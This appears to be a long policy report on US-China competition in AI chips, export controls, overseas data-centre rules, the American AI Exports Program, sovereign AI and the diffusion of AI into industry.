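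Two people told reporters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Chinese technology companies were asking for them at the time. If the number is right, Beijing was keeping out about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei makes in a year. But it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in another period or country, or the sources may have exaggerated.

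On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Licensed sales also make it harder to tell who ends up with a chip. *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026) cites procurement records indicating that a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October despite being on an American blacklist. The chips could have come from a licensed shipment or from smugglers.

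### Closing the overseas routes

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system. Some exporters then wondered whether they still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Singapore. On May 31, 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in guidance that they did. The requirement dates from 2023 and depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

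The guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using chips already in place until further notice, but it did not define the phrase (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). It did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips that somebody else owned.

Nvidia acted on rentals shortly before the government did. It told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

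The US government's own rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries.

The rule regulates renting indirectly, by attaching a condition to the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant compute" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The condition stays with the chip after the first sale. A Malaysian operator that bought chips for local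 customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese developer would need a licence for the change. The condition also applies if a foreign manufacturer has built the chip into its own server.

Compute is significant above 12 million TPP. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equated 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ (790,000,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760 H100s

That is a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks. Meituan's training run used about 50 times as much. Sites that share work over a network count as one "linked" data centre, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster across several buildings.

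The rule also requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if the exporters file monthly reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop. They must also identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

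### What the November rule leaves open

A Chinese company can still rent up to about 760 H100s' worth of compute without a licence at each of several unconnected data centres. This would be enough to serve customers or run small experiments, but not to train a large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly and connected sites would count as one towards the limit.

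The rule also exempts recommendation systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The same chips can train a language model, so a cloud company relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running, and a customer training a language model has a reason not to say so.

The rule may not cover data centres inside the United States either. It applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries, and a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs at home never leaves the country. Stan describes the rule as covering data centres anywhere, so officials may read it more broadly.

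Smugglers also bypass the licensing system. The new paperwork in Malaysia and Singapore may make large diversions easier to detect, but companies that lose access to rented chips will probably pay more for smuggled ones.

How strict the rule is will depend mostly on Washington, since officials could approve many licence applications or none. The rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released it, expecting to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. Congress could make the policy harder to reverse. The House has passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed reviewing chip licences themselves.

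### What Chinese labs stand to lose

Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. People familiar with the company told reporters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)).

Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier when Moonshot released it. By a rough calculation, if every new Moonshot model started two months behind and the next came six months later, the lag would grow from two months to eight before each release and average five. With a year between releases, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. A model trained with less compute would probably also start further behind. But other Chinese labs release models in between, so the national lag would grow by less than Moonshot's.

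The prediction comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not impose. A lab might stress the damage to get the rule relaxed or play it down to attract investors.

Zhipu, also called Z.AI, has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation and thought the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. If the company's assessment of its own product is right, better methods are making up for part of the chip shortage.

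The first commercial effects appeared within weeks. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. At Tencent's price of about $80,000 per B200, that would be about 160,000 chips. Their computing power would equal about 400,000 H100s, nearly half of Huawei's output in 2026. The real number of chips could be quite different because contracts vary in length. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to move training to China and run their models abroad, which would fit a rule that does not restrict small, separate sites.

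### The argument that controls backfire

Jensen Huang has said that American export policy has "already largely backfired". The argument is that if Chinese companies can't get Nvidia chips, they have to buy Huawei's, even if those are worse. Huawei then has a protected market and can spend the revenue on new designs and factories. Its customers' engineers find faults and adapt their models to its hardware, so the next chip is easier to use. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* adds that every useful Chinese model creates more work for Chinese data centres, and so more demand for Chinese chips.

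Nvidia would earn a great deal if Washington accepted this argument. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in one quarter, even while Beijing was holding back imports. Nvidia's financial interest does not make the argument wrong, and several facts support it.

Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The price of the Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that China seemed to introduce its own chips faster as the American controls tightened.

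Nvidia had 66% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2024. Analysts at Bernstein forecast early in 2026 that its share could fall to about 8% in the coming years, and Huang said in the spring that it had already reached zero. But Nvidia later sold chips in China again, and its sales there in the quarter to October were about four-fifths of the $3 billion that Huawei's forecast implies for an average quarter.

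Market shares also leave out rented and smuggled chips. King's lower limit for rented chips and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled ones add up to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei makes in a year. Chinese companies had lost much of their official supply from Nvidia but were still using its chips.

Some of Huawei's growth was only partly domestic substitution, because part of the $7.5 billion came from chips built with foreign dies and memory.

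### The reply

China began trying to make its own chips before the US controls. Beijing set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, a year before Washington blacklisted the company and four years before the general controls on AI chips. The controls could still have sped up this effort.

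Beijing's behaviour since 2025 is stronger evidence that Huawei's market does not depend on American controls for protection. When Washington relaxed its controls, which should have exposed Huawei to competition, China restricted the H20 and then the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that allowing H200 sales does not appear to have changed China's drive for home-made chips. The Institute for Progress had argued that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington did.

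The argument also depends on more demand leading to more chips. Huawei already sells everything it can make, and memory limits its output. Extra orders raise its prices and revenue, but money can't buy the foreign tools that other export controls keep out of China. More revenue could help Huawei's suppliers expand over several years. The effect on software is more plausible, since engineers can fix bugs and rewrite code without restricted equipment.

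Huawei can win most of the Chinese market while China's share of the world's compute falls. Huawei's revenue is expected to grow 1.6-fold, while the computing power sold worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year. Its compute is probably growing more slowly than its revenue because its prices have risen. Even if its compute grew as fast as its revenue, and both rates continued, its share of world output would shrink each year to 64% (1.6 ÷ 2.5) of the previous year's, leaving about a quarter of the original share after three years.

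The controls would backfire in terms of compute if they caused China to make more extra chips than they kept out. Suppose the controls keep out 1 million H100-equivalents a year, and Chinese output starts at 1.1 million in 2026.

| Yearly growth in Chinese output | Output in 2027 and 2028 together | Extra output because of controls | Imports lost | Net effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, without controls | 4.1 million | – | – | – |
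| 60%, with controls | 4.6 million | 0.5 million | 2 million | loses 1.5 million |
| 100%, with controls | 6.6 million | 2.5 million | 2 million | gains 0.5 million |

These growth rates are invented, and nobody has measured how the controls affect the real one. The example shows that protection would have to raise the growth of Chinese production a great deal, in an industry short of memory and machines.

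The backfire argument is stronger when it is about influence instead of compute. Creative Strategies points out that China does not need to match Nvidia, only to have enough chips of its own to keep working if foreign chips become harder to get. A country in that position could have a tenth of America's compute and still have little to fear from a threat to cut off Nvidia. Huang wants to keep China dependent by selling it more chips, but Beijing limits imports to avoid that dependence, so Washington may not be able to preserve it.

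### Evidence that would separate the two views

Huawei's output is the simplest indicator of how fast Chinese chips are replacing American ones. To keep its share of a world market that grows 2.5-fold a year, Huawei would have to make about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027. Epoch AI expects it to make only about 1 million in 2028 if it has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei made far more than that without foreign memory, substitution would be going much faster than the sceptics expect, though this alone would not show that the controls were the reason.

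To tell whether American chips take customers from Huawei, one has to compare its position when those chips are available with its position when they are not. The quarter to October 2026 was a small test, because Nvidia's sales to China resumed. If those sales had been taking customers from Huawei, its orders should have weakened, but in September Huawei was still admitting that it could not keep up with demand. This is some evidence that Nvidia was not taking Huawei's customers, but Nvidia's sales were too small and too brief to settle much.

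The hardware behind China's best models would show whether the engineering feedback is working. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that DeepSeek was still running most of its models' work on Western chips. If most leading Chinese models of 2027 and 2028 come from Chinese chips and stay as close to the American frontier as today's, the case that export controls backfire will be much stronger. If developers switch to Huawei and fall further behind, they will have replaced Nvidia's chips with less capable ones.

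The February deadline should make this easier to judge. Until now, Chinese labs could rent Nvidia's best chips whenever Huawei's chips fell short, so they had less reason to put up with Huawei's software. If Washington enforces the rule, many labs will lose that option at about the same time.

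## Who supplies AI to the rest of the world

Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor a leading chipmaker, so they buy, rent or download AI from companies abroad. Their choices help determine how much power the United States gains from its lead in computing power. Foreign customers provide revenue that suppliers can spend on chips and research. They also spread the supplier's technical standards, since engineers who have learned one company's tools tend to use them again for the next system.

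A government gains leverage when foreign customers depend on its companies. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, predicts that any US administration will use access to advanced technology as both a reward and a threat for as long as American labs stay ahead. Suppliers can also give their governments access to data. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that American and Chinese laws compel companies to answer their own government's data requests even when the data is stored abroad. Large AI data centres may also have military uses, so the US government wants a say in who controls those that contain American chips.

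### Chips, cloud, models and applications

A country can get each layer of its AI from a different place. A ministry might rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company, run one of Alibaba's models on them, and use the model through a local firm's application. The ministry would then appear as a customer of American AI in statistics on chips and as a user of Chinese AI in statistics on models.

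American companies are strongest in chips. They design nearly all of the world's AI compute, while Huawei has barely begun to export.

They also lead in operating data centres. Richardson and colleagues catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and looked up who runs each one. They used each project's value as a rough measure of its computing power.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of their value | Share of AI projects | Share of their value |
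|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The data end in 2024, before the largest deals in the Persian Gulf, and probably understate China's share because less is published about Chinese projects. But even if Chinese companies ran every project with an unknown operator, their share of the total value would be 41%, still less than the American share. Chinese operators were concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

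Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. In February 2026, Chinese models were also the starting point for 70% of new derivatives, which are versions adapted for a particular purpose.

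Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. All other Chinese models together had about 210 million, less than half as many as Meta's Llama. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of all downloads in the study. Many of these can run on a single chip, and they are hundreds of times smaller than Moonshot's Kimi K3. The large Chinese models that come closest to the American frontier therefore contribute little to China's lead in downloads. Developers downloaded two large American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, 17 to 20 times as often as Lambert and Brand's baseline for models of that size, while the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell below their baselines.

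Download counts also measure use poorly. An automated test that downloads a model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads it once and serves a million people adds one. The regional totals group models by the location of the developer's headquarters, not the downloader's location, so they don't show how much of the Chinese lead comes from downloads in third countries.

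Token counts are a closer measure of use. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Among the ten most-used open models on it each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures leave out closed models, which are the main products of OpenAI and Anthropic.

American companies probably earn far more revenue from AI than Chinese companies do. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic alone was bringing in revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year. Alibaba lets anyone download its Qwen models for free, and it earns money if the user also rents its cloud. A Malaysian company that runs Qwen on its own Nvidia chips has paid Nvidia but not Alibaba. China could therefore supply most of the open models that other countries use while American companies collect most of the money.

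Applications are the hardest layer to measure. American software companies have a large presence abroad, and Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. European companies such as SAP and Siemens are also strong in business and industrial software.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to persuade other countries to buy American AI technology. The program supports full-stack exports, in which a group of companies offers hardware, data services, models, cybersecurity and applications as one package. American officials show foreign buyers a "menu" of approved packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that chosen packages get faster export-licence reviews, help from diplomats and priority referrals for federal financing.

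The rules are meant to prevent customers from combining American chips with Chinese models. As GPPi describes them, at least 51% of a package's hardware by value should be American, American owners should control the model developer, and no package may include a Chinese open-weight model. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a foreign "national champion" in its own country, so France's Mistral, for example, could provide the models in a package for French customers.

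Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline at the end of June 2026. Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials said 78 was far fewer than expected, according to a Politico report cited by GPPi. On November 16 the department approved the first 33 packages. From November 30 companies could also apply for help with a single deal, without offering every layer. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, because the administration has started to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

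Approval only makes a package available, and foreign customers still have to buy it. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommended judging the programme by how quickly data centres open, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their contracts. It warned against building ahead of demand, citing Microsoft and the Emirati company G42's planned 1 GW data centre in Kenya, which had reportedly stalled.

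The US government has little money to influence companies compared with what they spend themselves. The two agencies most likely to finance exports have about $305 billion for all their work over six years, or about $51 billion a year. IFP compares this with the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026 alone. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that Washington may approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

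Direct negotiations between governments have produced larger commitments. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, November 23, 2026) set out a plan to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, though Qatar doesn't have to buy them all. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. If each chip is as powerful as the average Nvidia chip made in 2026, the total would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a third more than Huawei's expected output for that year.

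### The risk of being cut off

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The models' hacking abilities reportedly prompted the order. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

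Washington had lifted these controls by August, according to GPPi. But companies and governments abroad, even in allied countries, now have to plan for the possibility of losing access to an American model within days.

The November rule gave foreign buyers another reason to worry by requiring licences for five countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that the US government may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. IFP had named Brazil and Indonesia among the places where the export programme should focus, since American and Chinese companies are competing for influence there. Washington is therefore making American chips harder to buy in countries where it is also promoting them.

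Since American companies are largely exempt from the five-country requirement, the easiest way for a customer in Jakarta or São Paulo to use the best American chips may be to rent them from an American cloud company. Renting gives Washington more control than selling the chips would and makes the customer more dependent.

Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Days before the rule came out, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres were on hold (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

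In September, Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a $494 million project to keep sensitive data under national control, despite strong American opposition, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* notes that, if it chose them, it would be the first government known to have picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. But the project is worth only about 0.5% of the country's data-centre investment since 2021, and Malaysia told the rest of its industry to obey the American rules.

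There is little evidence so far that fear of being cut off has driven many customers to China. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads almost a year before the order to Anthropic, and Lambert and Brand's data end three months before it. Lambert and Brand suggest a simpler reason for the Chinese lead: people who want an open model tend to pick the best one, so a slightly better model can get much more use. The Malaysian project is better evidence that fear of a cutoff drives customers to China, but its stated aim is control over data, which Malaysia could have wanted without the events of June.

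### What sovereign AI can provide

Many governments have responded to such risks by planning sovereign AI, which they would control themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski think that few countries can afford to train frontier models. That cost multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, so after three years it would be 8 to 43 times as high. A smaller country can more realistically control where its models run, what data they use and who may use them. The two researchers also recommend negotiating guarantees of access, sharing computing power with neighbours and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

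A government that has downloaded an open-weight model and has the chips to run it can keep using it whatever the American or Chinese government decides, but it gives up some quality. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. Kimi completed 17 steps on average and the whole attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help with such a task.

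The Chinese government is not obliged to let its companies keep publishing their models, and US policymakers have debated restricting American companies' use of Chinese ones. If a country keeps a Chinese model as a backup, its copy could become outdated, or its American business partners might not be able to use it.

### What Huawei has sold abroad

A country that wants chips the US government can't withhold has to persuade Huawei to deliver them. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) and *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for two new markets. *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported that Malaysia had not announced a supplier by September 8. The last row of the table comes from *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing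 service to overseas markets* (TechNode, 2026).

| Market | Huawei's offer | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | Ascend chips | under consideration, June 2026 |
| South Korea | first sales of its AI chips there | planned for late 2026 |
| Egypt | 2,008 Ascend chips | bid, August 2026 |
| Malaysia | Ascend 910Cs, number unknown | under evaluation, September 2026 |
| Cloud customers abroad | rented Ascend 950 clusters | on sale since November 30, 2026 |

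Only the cloud service is known to be on sale, and TechNode names no customers for it. If the chips are in China, Huawei can serve foreign customers without exporting any hardware, but they have to send their data to China, which would not suit a government that wants to keep its data in its own country.

Huawei's bid in Egypt is the best documented. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, describes 1,408 Ascend 950DTs for training models and 600 more chips for running them. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, the whole order would equal about 1,000 H100s, or some 260 average Nvidia chips. It would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

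The State Department nevertheless began to put together a competing offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Cairo a few days later and agreed with Egypt's president to expand cooperation on AI, but judging by the title of Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026), the US won the main deal.

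Huawei's main problem is a shortage of chips. It recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming tight component supplies, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 in Inner Mongolia, half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026. The 910C that Malaysia was considering depends on foreign memory that Huawei will soon use up.

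Huawei can still spare enough chips for a few small exports to win customers' trust. The Egyptian order would take about 0.1% of the chips it makes in 2026. Pixel Magazine compares this approach to Huawei's rise from near obscurity to the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment. But exporting a tenth of its 2026 output would supply about 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than 8% of what Washington may authorise for Qatar alone.

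The shortage matters much less for open-weight models, because customers run them on chips they already have. This lets China gain users abroad without giving up any computing power at home. Since most of those chips are American, successful Chinese models can increase demand for Nvidia's products.

### How hard it is to switch

Lock-in means that a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. Switching saves money if the total savings over time exceed the one-off cost of moving. Moving to a different cloud service costs more than replacing a model. As an invented example, suppose a government agency could save $3 million a year with a cheaper supplier. If it only had to replace a model, at a cost of $500,000, it would recover that cost in two months. If it had to move all its data and software to a different cloud for $9 million, it would need three years.

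Models are easy to replace. A developer has to adjust instructions, repeat tests and perhaps retrain an adapted version, but can usually keep the data and the rest of the software. Users of open models have switched quickly. European models, almost all from Mistral, were the basis of 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Qwen, which replaced them, could lose its position just as fast. Some users stay, since Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives despite few recent releases.

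Chips are harder to replace, mainly because of software. A company that has written its own code for Nvidia's CUDA would have to adapt it to Huawei's less mature system, while one that only runs popular open models can rely on others to do most of that work. But chips age, so every buyer has to choose a supplier again within several years. If Huawei had enough good chips to sell by then, today's Nvidia customers could switch without throwing away useful hardware.

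Customers can stay with an application for a long time because their staff know how to use it and it contains their records. This benefits the software company more than the model developer. Salesforce's AI agents, for instance, can run on its own models or other companies', so Salesforce could switch models without losing the customer.

Cloud services probably create the strongest lock-in. IFP argues that a cloud company keeps earning from computing, software tools and applications, and that a Chinese rival would have to match all of these to replace it. But if a customer buys American chips outright, a Chinese company could install its own software on them. An American cloud operator can also see roughly how customers use the chips and can cut off their access.

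IFP acknowledges that most countries want American technology without becoming dependent on it. It suggests building the data centres in the customer's country and using confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it. These measures address the fear of spying, but an American company could still switch off the service if Washington ordered it to. Customers who expect to be cut off have a reason to pay for moving away from American suppliers even if it saves them no money, so Washington weakens its hold on them each time it cuts someone off.

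## How AI reaches factories and the wider economy

Most of the economic gain from AI would have to come from using it at home, though selling it abroad brings in revenue and some influence. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that use at home decides which countries become great powers. If Ding is right, a lead in chips or models is worth little to a country whose businesses are slow to adopt AI.

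### Ding's theory of diffusion

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that almost every industry can use. According to the older leading-sector theory, a country rises by inventing such a technology first and dominating a fast-growing new industry. Ding thinks it rises by spreading the technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whoever invented it. That depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

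One of Ding's cases is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany had the top chemists and the leading chemical industry, so the older theory would have predicted a German rise, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises his argument that American factories of all kinds adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, and that American companies used basic chemical processes in many industries.

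Electricity shows why the process is slow. In an interview for ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), Ding describes factories in which one steam engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with several electric motors, each driving a group of machines. The large gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. Electricity took about four decades to raise productivity across the economy. Ding dates modern AI from 2012, when deep learning first clearly beat older methods at recognising images, and expects no huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. Four decades from 2012 would be 2052, so AI could spread much faster than electricity did and still fit his forecast.

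The theory doesn't necessarily favour China. Ding judged the United States better placed to spread AI, because its software engineers work in more parts of the economy and its businesses have made fuller use of earlier digital technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports Ding's view that China is much worse at diffusion than people usually assume. But Ding formed these judgements before China's latest push to get AI into its industries.

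Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, points out that a general-purpose technology is hard to recognise before it has spread. Another reviewer, David Kang, objects that China has four times America's population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He adds that China's economy is about 65% as large as America's, while Japan's reached 71% in the 1990s and still fell back.

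### AI that does the adopting itself

Unlike electric motors, AI might be able to redesign the factories that use it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, ask whether AI is a special case because it can replace workers and copy itself. An AI agent could write the code that connects a model to a company's old software, plan a new production line and train the staff. The shortage of engineers that slowed earlier technologies would then matter much less. Running many agents takes many chips, so the American compute lead would help with adoption too. In a RAND simulation of the years 2025 to 2045, an economy that embraces AI agents can grow 3.8 percentage points faster than one that uses AI only as a tool, although RAND does not offer this as a prediction.

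*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the reply, which is that regulators, liability rules, infrastructure and the need to reorganise companies will delay adoption however capable the AI is. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If adoption takes K years of planning, programming and training, followed by P years of construction, approvals and bargaining, and AI speeds up only the first part by a factor of s, the total time is

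T = K / s + P

Suppose a factory needs four years of the first kind of work and six of the second to adopt AI. If AI does the first kind ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4. It can't fall below six unless AI also speeds up the second kind. An accounting firm might need four years of the first kind and one of the second, so its total would fall from five years to 1.4. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why AI may speed up its own adoption much more in offices than in factories.

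Early user numbers don't settle the argument. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but trying a chatbot costs almost nothing and changes little about how a company works. Ding similarly regards Chinese hospitals' announcements that they have "integrated" DeepSeek as publicity.

### China's push for adoption

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI+ initiative, which sets targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AI that matches humans at everything.

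In China, local governments subsidise companies' use of AI models, which are already cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a set of benchmarks in January 2026 (Luong, 2026). *Two Loops*, Luong's paper, was written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. It explains the low Chinese prices partly by customers' reluctance to pay for software. Low prices help AI spread, but they also leave Chinese developers with less money for chips.

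The government is also creating demand for robots. *The Deployment Gap*, by Cheung, reports that in June 2026 Beijing told provinces and state-owned companies to put humanoid robots to work in real factories, warehouses and hospitals. By the end of the year, it wants to find more than 100 valuable uses for the robots and be able to deploy tens of thousands of them. It plans to test a robot in one workplace and then copy what works to similar ones.

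### The two feedback loops

Luong argues that open models and manufacturing strengthen each other through two loops. In the first, which is in software, a Chinese lab publishes a model, other developers adapt it, and their improvements help the next round of models. For example, ByteDance built a small model for describing videos on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and in late 2025 it was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.

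In the second loop, a manufacturer takes a small open model and trains it further on pictures from its own production line. As the model inspects products, it generates more data, which the manufacturer uses to improve it so that it can take on harder jobs. In one factory in Guangdong, AI that analyses images from high-definition cameras reduced the equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

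This second loop needs few advanced chips, because adapting a small model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. Luong therefore thinks that American export controls barely affect this loop, and that it could give China a durable advantage even if its best models stay behind.

The weak point is the step from collecting factory data to building better models. Luong gives examples of factories that collect data, but doesn't measure how much this has improved the models that other companies use. Tang Jie of Zhipu wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data. Beijing lets companies record data as an asset in their accounts, which encourages them to collect it but may also make them less willing to give it away. Data from one task may also be of little use for another.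 For example, training a model on pictures of scratched phone cases may not teach it much about welding.

American companies can also use the software loop, since a factory in Ohio can download Qwen as easily as one in Guangdong. But the Ohio factory doesn't have access to the Guangdong factory's data, so any lasting Chinese advantage would have to come mainly from the second loop.

### Factories and robots

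China produces roughly 30% of the world's manufacturing value added, and the United States about 17%. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of all those installed worldwide, and had 2,027,000 in use. This table's 2025 robot figures come from the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and its spending and user figures come from Luong.

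| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing | roughly 30% | roughly 17% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 |
| Share of world robot installations, 2025 | 59% | about 6% |
| AI investment by large cloud companies, 2025 | under $40 billion | at least $350 billion |
| People using AI, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |

China's share of new robots is about twice its share of manufacturing, while America's is less than half its share of manufacturing. But because China started late and has a huge workforce, it had only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, compared with 449 in Germany. The United States was also ahead of China, according to The Robot Report. China's figures imply about 122 million manufacturing workers, so it would need another 3.5 million robots to reach Germany's level. Adding them would take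 almost ten years at the 2025 rate, even if no existing robots wore out.

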